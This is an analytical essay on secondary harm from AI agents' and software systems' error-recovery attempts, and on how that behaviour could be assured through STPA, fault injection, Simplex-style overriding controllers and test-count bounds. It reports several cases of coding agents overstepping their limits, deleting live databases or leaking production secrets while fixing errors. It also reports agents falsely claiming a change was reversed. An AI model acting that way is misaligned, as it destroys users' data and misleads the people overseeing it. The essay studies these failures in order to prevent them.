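2. Conditions after a failure differ so much from normal ones that ordinary testing reveals little about them.
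3. Developers and regulators specify, test and report this behaviour less than normal behaviour.
4. More effort here would therefore prevent more harm than the same effort elsewhere.

Even if automated systems' responses to their own errors cause much of the harm, and few people study those responses, preventing the first errors could still be a better use of time because it might take less effort.

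### How much severe harm comes from the response

The best evidence is more than a decade old and comes from distributed software, which spreads its work across many machines. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 randomly selected, user-reported failures in five data systems. They classed 48 as catastrophic because all or most users lost access or data. In 92 percent of those 48, the software had detected an error that need not have been serious and then handled it wrongly. The same was true of only 25 percent of the other failures. About 44 of the roughly 82 failures with faulty error handling were catastrophic, compared with 4 of the remaining 116.

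In one case, a computer with faulty memory misread almost every block of data it fetched from a shared file system and reported each one as corrupt. The system's coordinating server accepted the reports without checking the stored copies and marked the blocks as unrecoverable, so every user lost access to data that was intact. In another case, a brief glitch in the coordinating server made every storage server in the cluster shut down. The developers had intended the shutdown only for incompatible software versions, but their code triggered it on any error.

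These two cases are secondary harm, but many of the others are not. In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, the software ignored the error or only logged it, and the developers fixed one of these by adding a retry. Excluding those cases and one unfinished error handler leaves at most about two-thirds of the 48 failures in which the software's response could have done the damage.

Lorin Hochstein, the reliability engineer who writes Surfing Complexity, conjectures more broadly that when reliable systems fail badly, the cause is usually a minor fix or one of their own safeguards. He bases this on the two Amazon outages described earlier and a third, in October 2012, which involved a memory leak in a program that monitored the health of storage servers. That program was a safeguard, but the leak was not a response to a failure. In a later interview with InfoQ, he reasoned that added safeguards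 make a system more complex and can interact with the rest of it in unexpected ways.

The same reasoning lies behind Hochstein's August 2026 forecast in Surfing Complexity that AI agents will one day make an outage worse by trying to repair it. To be useful, such agents need permission to change live systems without asking, and Hochstein imagines engineers having to fight agents that keep attempting repairs. He expects more capable models to be harder to predict, because they may pursue a goal in ways no colleague would. The forecast is plausible, and the AWS outage of October 2025 was similar in that engineers had to switch off an automatic failover. But Hochstein gives no date or probability.

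The available counts for AI agents seem to contradict the premise. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) sorted 199 agent incidents by cause and found only two in which an agent's attempt to recover from an error led to the harm. When they rebuilt incidents of this kind as tests, only one of five current models caused any harm, and it did so in 17 percent of its few runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces the original error to the recovery phase in only four of 95 failed runs.

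Both counts probably understate problems in behaviour after an error, because they record where the trouble began. Wang, Alam and colleagues gave each incident a single cause, the one closest to the agent's decision. They filed the DataTalks.Club deletion under "wrong target", although the agent was clearing up after a mistake. Reclassifying that case would raise their count by half. The count from the 95 runs has the same limitation, since an error that began in planning and grew during recovery would count as a planning error.

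A larger collection shows that improvised recoveries do go wrong, but not how often. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, confirmed 547 safety failures in public issue reports about AI coding tools and rated 326 of them high or critical. One agent noticed a process using about four processors' worth of computing time and responded by starting more servers. Another, trying to resolve a connection error, read a local file and sent production secrets to an outside company's logs. More than 65 percent of the failures arose during bug fixing or setup and configuration. But fixing a bug at a developer's request is ordinary work for a coding agent, so this figure doesn't measure the share that came from recovery.

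### The missing base rate

All these collections, except the tests rebuilt from the 199 incidents, start from something that went wrong. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), for example, holds 487 records and usefully separates real harm from demonstrated attacks, but it does not count a successful repair as an incident. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the same bias in their sample, which left out the many errors that software handled correctly.

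The bias matters because good safeguards can raise the share of harm that the safeguards themselves cause. The table compares two hypothetical services over a year.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that triggered a recovery action | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Major outages expected without recovery | 100 | 3 |
| Outages that recovery prevented | 98 | 1 |
| Outages that recovery failed to prevent | 2 | 2 |
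| Outages that recovery caused | 3 | 3 |
| Total major outages | 5 | 5 |

The incident reports from A and B would look the same. In each service, recovery caused three of the five major outages, and did so in 0.3 percent of its attempts. Hochstein's conjecture could be true of both services, even though A had 95 fewer outages than it would have had without recovery and B had two more.

To tell the services apart, an investigator would need to know how often recovery ran (including the times nobody noticed), how each attempt ended, and how the fault would have ended without it. Logs can supply the first two. The third is harder to estimate, and might require replaying a sample of the faults in a test copy of the service with recovery switched off.

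*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports how often AI agents recover from errors. Duan and colleagues identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs, and the agents recovered from 725 of them (52 percent) without outside help. The recovery rate was 55 percent for tasks on a desktop computer and 33 percent for tasks on websites. The study did not measure whether the agents' recovery attempts damaged anything else.

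### Whether ordinary tests reveal what happens after a failure

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested the second premise directly by running each task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault. Two commercial models completed 79 percent of the normal runs. In the faulty runs, the service carried out a request but its confirmation never arrived, and the agent's software sent the request again. Of the tasks that a model had completed normally, it finished only 21 percent correctly with the fault. A developer who looked only at the normal runs would not have seen these failures.

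The size of the drop depends on when the fault occurs. On four of the tasks, Sah and colleagues compared faults at three moments.

| When the fault occurred | Correct with a plain retry | Correct with a check before retrying |
|---|---|---|
| Before the service changed anything | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before confirmation | 43% | 75% |

These percentages again cover only tasks the model could complete normally. If the failure happens before anything has changed, trying again is safe and checking first adds nothing. If it happens partway through a change, even an agent that checks may find a half-finished state it cannot repair. The main comparison had only 12 tasks and this one had four, so the exact percentages are uncertain. They also reflect a fixed rule for resending requests, so they are a poor measure of the models' own judgement.

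A fresh test also lacks the agent's own earlier mistakes, which stay in its notes as it continues working. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that a conventional integrity check can confirm that a stored note is undamaged but not that it is true. In 72 percent of the 95 failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, but no response removed the error. SecondChance found a similar weakness in agents resuming from a mistake, with the best model completing only 16 percent of recoveries unaided.

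The strongest objection comes from Yuan and colleagues' own data. They judged that a unit test, a small automated test of one part of a program, could reproduce 77 percent of the 198 failures. Almost all the failures needed no more than three machines to reproduce. Simple testing of the error-handling code would have caught the faults behind 58 percent of the catastrophic failures. So the developers mostly had adequate methods but had not applied them to the error-handling code.

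The premise therefore holds for tests of normal operation but not for testing in general. Developers can deliberately drop a confirmation or make a server fail, and use familiar methods to see what happens. This works less well for combinations of events that nobody has thought of. About a third of the catastrophic failures involved complex error-handling mistakes in situations the developers had not foreseen. The two sensor spikes on Qantas flight 72 were a similar case.

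### Who studies recovery

Researchers have studied how AI agents use stored information much more than how to reverse its effects. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next, such as a user's preferences, permissions or unfinished jobs. Of those works, 269 dealt with retrieving this information and 200 with writing it, but only 27 included any form of rollback.

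Even the count of 27 overstates the work on the hardest problem, undoing an effect in the outside world such as a payment, because it also includes work on restoring an agent's memory and reversing a partly completed job. Ding and colleagues say that work on outside effects is rarer still. But an agent may retrieve information at every step and need a rollback only occasionally, so equal numbers for retrieval and rollback would not be a sensible target. The survey also covers only one area of research and does not count the products companies use.

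Al Hasan and Biswas found a sharper mismatch between research and practice. Of the 547 failures they confirmed, 134 involved destructive operations, such as deleting a user's work without permission, and 86 involved an unsupported claim, such as saying that a change had been reversed when it had not. None of the 185 research papers they selected covered either problem. But their literature search ended in December 2025 and mainly covered leading conferences, so it missed most of the recent work on recovery.

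Research on recovery has grown quickly. Dokme and colleagues compare SecondChance with nine other recovery benchmarks, two from 2025 and seven from 2026. Engineers also had many of the underlying methods long before AI agents existed, though agent developers may have been slow to adopt them. The idea of pairing each step of a long transaction with a compensating action dates to 1987, according to Sah and colleagues, who also cite a 1992 method for recovering a database from a log of its changes.

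The new benchmarks still provide little evidence about secondary harm. Dokme and colleagues judged that only one of the nine, UndoBench, fully checks for side effects, that two others do so partly, and that none fully scores whether the agent told the user about the error. They had an interest in showing what their rivals lacked, but the pattern fits the rest of the evidence. Researchers now often test whether an agent can finish its task after an error, but much less often whether its attempt to recover damaged something else.

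### Whether the effort would be better spent elsewhere

Suppose that a share s of severe harm comes from responses to errors, and that a given budget would prevent either a fraction f of that harm or a fraction g of the rest. Spending it on responses prevents more harm only if sf is greater than (1 − s)g. If responses cause a quarter of severe harm, f has to be more than three times g. Neglect is a reason to expect a high f, because the first improvements in a neglected area are often easy. But nobody has a reliable estimate of s for AI agents, so the fourth premise is a guess.

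Some evidence suggests that f can be high. Yuan and colleagues turned the simplest mistakes in their sample into three rules and wrote a program, Aspirator, that checks code against them. They estimate that fixing what it found would have prevented more than 30 percent of the catastrophic failures. When they ran it on nine established systems, it found 143 bugs and bad practices that developers fixed or confirmed. A single error handler may also deal with hardware faults, wrong settings and bugs, so correcting it can protect against initial errors that nobody has predicted.

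In UndoBench, too, one change greatly improved recovery. The agents attached keys to their requests, but many of the simulated services ignored them. The two commercial models recovered from only 33 percent of the lost confirmations, but from 97 percent once every service recognised the keys. Sah and colleagues got this improvement without making either model better at diagnosing errors.

The rival view is that preventing first errors, or limiting what an agent can reach, takes less effort. Wang, Alam and colleagues support it with 108 tests based on 96 real incidents. All but two of the tests had a matching version without the hazard blamed in the original report. In their version of the Replit deletion, the hazard was a set of software tests that wiped the live database, and the safe version used a temporary database. Five models repeated the reported harm in 18 to 33 percent of runs with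 the hazard and in at most 1 percent without it.

The low figure is partly a result of the design, because the researchers had checked that even reckless behaviour could not cause the harm in the safe version. Limiting an agent's access is useful for the same reason. If an agent has no password for the live database, its owner doesn't need to trust its judgement about that database, in ordinary work or during a repair. Of the 72 incidents that harmed someone outside a test or demonstration, Wang, Alam and colleagues attributed 23 to acting on the wrong target and 21 to high-impact actions without a suitable check. They advise developers to keep production credentials out of an agent's reach.

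Asking for confirmation also worked, as none of the five models caused harm in tests with that safeguard. But the simulated user approved only actions that the task called for, and real users are less dependable. Alexey Grigorev, for example, thought the agent's argument for "destroy" was logical. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 207 incidents and exploits involving damaged or leaked files, concludes that users cannot reliably tell what an agent's file operations will do.

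Limits on access can interfere with an agent's work. In the same study, 42 percent of the reports involved harm outside the agent's project, which suggests confining agents to the project folder. But they often need other files, such as a user's settings. An agent that repairs outages is even harder to confine, because it needs permission to restart a server or change a live setting, and the same permission could let it make the outage worse.

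For most agents, limiting access seems a better first step than improving recovery. A token with fewer permissions would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS whether the agent was fixing a mismatch or doing routine work, so limiting access reduces both first errors and secondary harm. Work on recovery is most justified for agents whose job requires dangerous permissions, like the ones in Hochstein's forecast.

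### Where the premises hold

The premises fare differently for physical machines, whose designers have planned for faults for much longer.

| Premise | Vehicles, aircraft and factory robots | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Responses cause much of the severe harm | Clear cases, but no overall share | Clear cases, but no reliable share |
| Ordinary tests reveal little | Largely true of tests in normal operation | True for some failures, such as a lost confirmation |
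| The behaviour gets less attention | Mostly false for aircraft and robots, partly true for automated cars | True of harm from recovery, though research is growing |
| More effort here would prevent more harm | Depends on the machine | Unproven; limits on access usually come first |

A collision can hide a person from a car's sensors, and a fault can bring a worker within reach of a robot, so tests of normal driving or production miss the most important conditions. Designers of aircraft and robots have known this for decades. Airbus had assessed the danger of an uncontrollable pitch-down before flight 72, and robot standards cover stopping and restarting in detail. Automatic ground collision avoidance shows that a carefully designed response can do a lot of good.

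The premise that behaviour after an error is neglected fits automated cars better. The ISO standard for stopping manoeuvres does not cover the decision to begin one, and the new UN rules may not require a report when a car stops somewhere unsafe. For factory robots, the best use of extra effort may be to enforce existing precautions, such as the lockout that Ajin's supervisors let workers skip.

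## How behaviour after an error could be assured

Where an AI agent's job requires dangerous permissions, limits on access are not enough, and its developer also needs a safety case for what the agent does after an error. For each recovery action, the safety case would have to establish six claims:

1. The trigger is right, meaning that the failure the system has detected really happened.
2. The conditions for acting safely hold, and something that the failure has not impaired has checked them.
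3. The effects are bounded, even if the system has misunderstood the situation.
4. The action does less harm than a stated alternative, such as waiting for a person.
5. The action ends within a set limit or hands over to someone who can finish it.
6. The people affected learn what happened.

For improvised recovery, the claims have to hold for anything the agent might compose.

### An agent with duplicate servers

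Suppose a company asks an AI agent to create two servers and a database for a booking system. The cloud provider creates them, but its reply gets lost. The agent sends the request again and later finds two identical sets. Customers are using one, and the agent proposes to delete the other. The spare set costs $2 an hour, and an engineer could look at it ten hours from now.

| Claim | Evidence for deleting the spare set | How the claim could be false |
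|---|---|---|
| Right trigger | The provider's log shows that the agent created both sets for one request | A colleague built the second set on purpose |
| Independent check | The provider's live records show no traffic or bookings in the spare set | The agent relies on its own notes, which list only one set |
| Bounded effects | The agent's credentials cover only what it created for this task | The credentials cover the company's whole account |
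| Better than the alternative | The expected damage is less than the $20 it costs to wait for the engineer | The spare set holds some customers' bookings |
| Ends or hands over | After ten minutes the agent stops and sends the engineer a list of what remains | The agent keeps looking for new ways to delete a server |
| People are told | The engineer gets a list of everything the agent created and deleted | The agent reports only that the booking system is ready |

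The independent check is probably the hardest to provide, because an agent tends to plan its repair from the same conversation in which the error arose. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that feeds agents false information, sets out when an observation can refute a false belief. The observation must come from a source at least as authoritative as the source of the belief, concern the same item in the relevant state, be independent of the fault, and be enough to contradict the belief.

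The lost reply left the agent's notes incomplete, so they are not independent of the fault. When both sets of servers use the same names, the provider's unique ID identifies the right server, but the name does not. An hour-old inventory may be out of date if customers have since moved to the other set.

Strong evidence for some of the six claims can partly make up for weaker evidence for others. If the agent can only switch off servers that it created, and an engineer can switch them back on within a minute, the developer can accept weaker evidence about the trigger. An agent with permission to delete anything in the account would need to be almost certain that the trigger had been met before it acted.

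Reporting an error should not depend on the agent, since most of the models in SecondChance did not report errors unless they had repair guidance. The software that carries out the deletion can send the engineer a message itself.

### Looking for unsafe commands

Before testing, the developer has to work out how the deletion could do harm. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed. As *RL-STPA* (2026) explains, STPA attributes accidents to inadequate control instead of to a chain of broken parts. Analysts list the losses to avoid, draw a diagram of what controls what, look for unsafe commands, work out why a controller might issue them, and write requirements to prevent them.

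In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and John Thomas describe four ways a command can be unsafe. They stress that whether a command is unsafe depends on the context. For example, the same command to an aircraft's automatic brakes is useful on landing but dangerous during takeoff. The table applies their four categories to the invented agent.

| How the command is unsafe | Aircraft brakes | Deleting the spare set |
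|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The brakes do not engage on landing | Both sets keep running, and each charges customers for the same bookings |
| The controller gives it | The brakes engage during a normal takeoff | The agent deletes the set that customers are using |
| The timing or order is wrong | The brakes engage too late after touchdown | The agent deletes a database before copying the bookings out of it |
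| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed enough | The agent stops halfway, and the website still sends customers to a deleted server |

Leveson and Thomas reserve the last category, stopping too soon or going on too long, for continuous commands. A single deletion is not continuous, but a clean-up that issues dozens of deletions can fail in much the same way.

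The analysts then ask why the agent might delete the wrong set of servers. Perhaps both sets have the same names, or an engineer moved customers from one set to the other after the agent last checked. Either possibility leads to a requirement the developer can enforce, for example that no server may be deleted within an hour of receiving customer traffic.

STPA lists hazards but does not estimate how often each will occur. Because it assumes the worst case, it can also lead to more restrictions than an agent can work with. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), participants who used STPA were on average 12 percent more effective than those who worked forward from the ways each part could fail, and 21 percent more effective than those who worked backward from an accident. They also took 22 and 28 minutes longer, respectively. The experiment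 concerned conventional software. Analysts cannot read a learned controller's program to find out when it would issue a command, so *RL-STPA* reinterprets STPA's steps.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA to AI agents in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. In their example, an agent that resolves calendar clashes moves a work meeting because of the user's medical appointment, then reveals the reason in an email to colleagues. They derive four kinds of rule from such hazards, which block an action, require it, allow it without asking, or ask the user to confirm it. Separate software applies the rules, so the agent cannot ignore them.

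For the duplicate servers, the rules might block any deletion outside the current task and allow the agent to switch off an idle server. They might also require it to message the engineer after every change and to get confirmation before deleting a database. Doshi and colleagues checked a formal model of the calendar agent and found that, with the rules in place, no sequence of steps up to a set length leaked private information. They had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a running agent.

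### Injecting faults

In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a failure and observe how the system responds. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication between agents, justifies this on the usual grounds that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in live use. For the booking system, a tester could drop or delay the provider's reply, or crash the agent's software just after the servers appear.

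Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, injected ten kinds of fault into software that carries out agents' requests. The full version of the software recorded each action before sending it, attached an idempotency key, and checked with the receiving system after a crash. It repeated no actions in 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, while each of three simpler versions repeated actions in 117.

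Software that avoids duplicate actions may still be unable to determine whether the original action succeeded. When Xu switched off only the step that consulted the receiving system, the software still repeated nothing, but it could not determine the outcome of any of 100 crashes. In the invented example, a key would have prevented the agent from creating the second set of servers. But if the agent crashed before the reply arrived, it might still be unable to determine whether the first set existed, and could misinform the engineer.

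The full version handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. When injected faults interfered with saving its evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved because it does not mark actions complete without a record. That is cautious, but it is a good outcome only if someone is ready to take over the unfinished work. Xu replayed requests that two models had written earlier, so the trials tested the software around the agent and not the models' judgement.

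An injected fault does not always test what the tester intended. In one test by He and colleagues, an airline's system fails to change a customer's flight but reports success. The agent could discover this by looking up the reservation, but it decides whether and when to do so. In 44 of 1,191 runs with various faults, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in only 17 of those 44 runs, so it would be misleading to count them all as cases of an agent disregarding evidence. A test of the duplicate servers should likewise record whether the agent had seen the provider's live records before it deleted anything.

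### Starting from a saved error

SecondChance, the benchmark from Dokme and colleagues, shows that a test can also begin just after an agent's own mistake. A developer could save a test account when both sets of servers exist, then make several copies. Customers would be using the first set in one copy, the second in another, and both in a third. An agent that always deletes the newer set would pass in the first copy and fail in the others.

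The developer can also use saved states to estimate secondary harm directly. They can start two copies from the same state, let the agent delete the spare set in one, and leave both sets running in the other. The estimate is the difference in harm between the two copies.

SecondChance includes a few errors like the invented one. In its AppWorld tests, unaided models never removed an unwanted record in 40 runs, even though a fix existed. With repair guidance, they removed it in 11 of 40 runs, but they restored a record that an agent had wrongly removed in only two of 60. These results cover just four errors of the first kind and six of the second, but they are a reason to switch a server off rather than delete it.

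Such tests can also help a developer decide when an agent should give up. On fixable errors in the other two environments, GPT-6.1-sol with guidance made 21 model calls per complete recovery, including those in failed attempts. Llama-3.3-70B, the weaker model, made 415, so letting it keep trying would mostly delay the handover.

A saved account cannot include the customers and colleagues who would react to a change, so the tester has to simulate them. Dokme and colleagues chose states with exactly one detected error left to repair, whereas a real incident may involve several at once. A collection of saved errors also does not show how often each kind occurs.

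### A simple controller that can override a complex one

Testing may miss some harmful recoveries, so a developer may also want a way to stop the agent while it works. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor checks a complex controller as it runs and, if it detects danger, switches to a simpler, better-understood controller.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses sorting to show how a simple program can guard against errors in a complex one. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove it for a fast, complicated one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, remove or change any, and they check that the result is in order. If the result is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is correct whatever mistakes the fast program makes.

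The Boeing 777 applies a similar principle. Its normal flight control software is complex, and its backup uses control laws from the older and simpler 747. The aircraft is supposed to stay within conditions that the backup can handle. For this to work, Sha writes, engineers must verify that the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part runs in time and works despite the expected faults.

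For the duplicate servers, the simple controller could be a short program between the agent and the cloud provider. It would allow a deletion only if the agent had created the server and the provider's records showed no recent traffic. Otherwise it would withdraw the agent's access, leave both sets running and alert the engineer.

Designers need to know which conditions the simple controller can still recover from. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that this becomes difficult to calculate for complex systems. In the cloud example, the simple program has to intervene before a deletion, because it cannot restore a lost database. Nesti and colleagues also warn that switching between two controllers can make a system unstable. If an agent kept restarting a server and the simple program kept stopping it, the two together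 could do more damage than either would alone.

A more basic difficulty is that a simple program can check whether a server is getting traffic, but not what the server is for. A server with no visitors may still hold the only copy of last year's accounts. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) contrasts Simplex, which usually keeps a physical process within formal limits, with checks on the cloud changes that agents propose. Whether a cloud change is a mistake depends on its meaning, so the assurance these checks give remains probabilistic.

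The simple controller's response is also a scripted recovery that relies on an assumption. For example, leaving both sets running is safe if they only cost money, but not if both charge customers. The developer therefore has to establish the same six claims for the override.

### When to act and when to wait

The fourth claim is that acting does less harm than a stated alternative, which is often waiting for a person. Suppose there is a probability p of a hidden danger, such as a person under a car, in which case acting would cause harm H. Waiting T seconds for a person avoids that danger, but the original failure causes harm at a rate of c per second in the meantime. The expected harm is p × H from acting and c × T from waiting.

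With illustrative values of p = 0.02, H = 100 and T = 30, the better choice depends on c.

| Harm per second of waiting, c | Cost of acting, p × H | Cost of waiting, c × T | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.3 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 2 | 3 | Act |

The two options are equally good when c is about 0.067. At the higher rate of 0.1, waiting would still be better if the person could answer within 20 seconds. Koopman's advice that a robotaxi should wait after a collision is therefore strongest where help comes quickly and the stationary car is in little danger.

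The calculation assumes that the person always notices the danger, that acting ends the original failure at once, and that both kinds of harm can be measured on one scale. If the person misses half of the dangers, the harm from waiting is c × T plus another 1, and acting becomes the better choice once c exceeds about 0.033. The calculation also assumes that harm builds up steadily. A car stopped on a railway crossing does almost no harm until a train arrives, so the average harm per second is a poor guide there.

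For the duplicate servers, waiting ten hours costs $20. Suppose deleting the wrong set would destroy $50,000 worth of bookings. Even a 1 percent chance of that mistake has an expected cost of $500, so the agent should wait. Deleting at once is better only if the chance is below 0.04 percent.

If the agent instead switches the spare set off and keeps its data, a mistake might cause a short outage costing $500. Acting is then better whenever the chance of a mistake is below 4 percent, assuming a switched-off server costs almost nothing. Limiting the possible damage has made the agent's judgement a hundred times less critical, which is a practical reason to prefer actions in Waghmare and Sufi's more reversible classes.

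### How many clean tests are enough?

The developer has to show that harmful recoveries are rare enough. If each test has a probability p of a harmful recovery, the chance that n independent tests produce none is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n tests go well, setting this chance equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper bound on p of about 3/n.

If an agent completes 300 tests without a harmful recovery, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its rate of harmful recoveries is about 1 percent. The true rate could be far lower, but the tests do not establish that, because an agent with a rate of 1 percent would still pass all 300 about one time in 20. If one of the 300 tests ended in a harmful recovery, the bound would rise to about 1.6 percent.

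Together with the previous calculation, this gives the number of tests needed. The developer would need about 7,500 clean tests to support a rate below 0.04 percent, which would justify deleting the spare set immediately, but only 75 to support a rate below 4 percent, which would justify switching the set off.

Waiting for failures to occur naturally would take far too long. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 tasks, collecting 300 failures takes three million tasks. An agent that did 1,000 tasks a day would need more than eight years.

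The bound is valid only if the tests are independent, and repeated trials often are not. Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, but all of them reused 24 constructed cases. In one comparison, the full software never left a change without a final record in 170 trials drawn from 12 cases. The bound is about 1.8 percent if every trial counts separately, but about 22 percent if repeating a case always gives the same result, because there are then effectively only 12 tests. The right figure probably lies between the two, and Xu warns against treating the trials as hundreds of separate cases.

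The bound also applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that developers should freeze a new version before testing it on fresh examples, and that an example is no longer fresh once they have used its result to change the agent. If an agent deletes the wrong server in one of 300 tests and its developer corrects the fault, a clean second run of the same tests is weak evidence about other failures. An agent that keeps rewriting its own instructions may never stay the same long enough to build a good record.

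Finally, each kind of failure needs its own tests. Three hundred tests with lost replies provide no evidence about how a system handles expired passwords, so a developer who wants a 1 percent bound for each of five kinds of failure needs 1,500 tests.

### Artificial failures and unpredictable recoveries

One objection to this testing is that failures testers cause on purpose may not resemble the ones that occur in use, and the evidence for this is fairly good. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave 13 open models the same error information and advice in different parts of the conversation, and the placement changed what the models did next. Some Llama models, for example, often stopped trying when the researchers removed the failed request from the conversation, but not when they kept it and added the advice in a new message. A tester who reproduces an error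 but not the way it reaches the agent could get the wrong result.

Developers can make artificial faults more realistic by copying the exact form of failures from their logs and by including saved errors that agents made themselves. Doubts about realism weaken good test results more than bad ones. An agent that deletes a live database after an artificial fault has shown a real weakness, provided that the same situation could arise in use, whereas good behaviour may only mean that the fault was too easy.

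The other objection is that nobody can assess an improvised recovery in advance, because nobody knows what it will be. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar point, stating that design, testing and verification cannot guarantee that a learned system will encounter only the behaviour its designers anticipated. It recommends adding enforcement while the system runs.

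Enforcement does not require a list of every way a system might try to recover from an error. The checker in Sha's sorting example works regardless of how the fast program sorts. Similarly, a program that blocks the deletion of any server with recent traffic works whether the agent uses Terraform, the provider's own tools or a method nobody expected, as long as every request has to pass through that program.

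This reply works only where the developer can say which results are unacceptable. Doshi and colleagues limit their approach to agents with narrow tasks because it is difficult to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. A developer could plausibly make a safety case for an agent that manages one booking system. It is hard to see how anyone could currently make one for a general coding agent that can use every password on an engineer's computer without removing its access to most of them.

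### Tools and guidance for agent developers

Several companies already offer tools for handling an agent's failed requests, although these cover only a small part of such a safety case. Woo and colleagues surveyed these tools in October 2026. Google's Agent Development Kit has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times and prompts the model to reflect on the failure. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, has components that handle errors and retries. OpenAI's kit turns a tool's error into a message to the model, and Anthropic's Claude Code lets developers add information after a failed request. The Model Context Protocol includes a flag for failed requests. Woo and colleagues found no controlled evaluation of the companies' error handlers.

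One method adds a sentence of advice for the model after an error. If the fault is temporary, the advice is that repeating the request should work; if permission was refused, it is to stop and inform the user. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately faulty tools, this raised success after visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 points for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on another benchmark, which included silent corruption.

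These tools respond to errors the software can recognise, so they would not help an agent that received a success message after creating the wrong thing. In the invented example, advice to retry can even cause the initial failure. Woo and colleagues treat a dropped connection as temporary, but caution that a request should be repeated only when doing so is safe.

The Model Context Protocol also lets a tool's maker label it as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi point out that the labels do not specify how to reverse an action or who has the authority to do so. An agent could learn from them that deleting a server is destructive, but not whether a backup exists.

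Tallam (2026) makes a broader proposal in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*. Besides allowing or refusing an action, the controlling software could pause the agent, call a person, reduce the agent's permissions, change the request, postpone the action or roll back its effects. These options would give a developer several ways to end a recovery or hand it over. An action would go ahead only if every relevant control approved it. Tallam has built and measured the decision-making part, but has not yet tested the whole system with a working agent, and argues for the design's safety properties without formally proving them.
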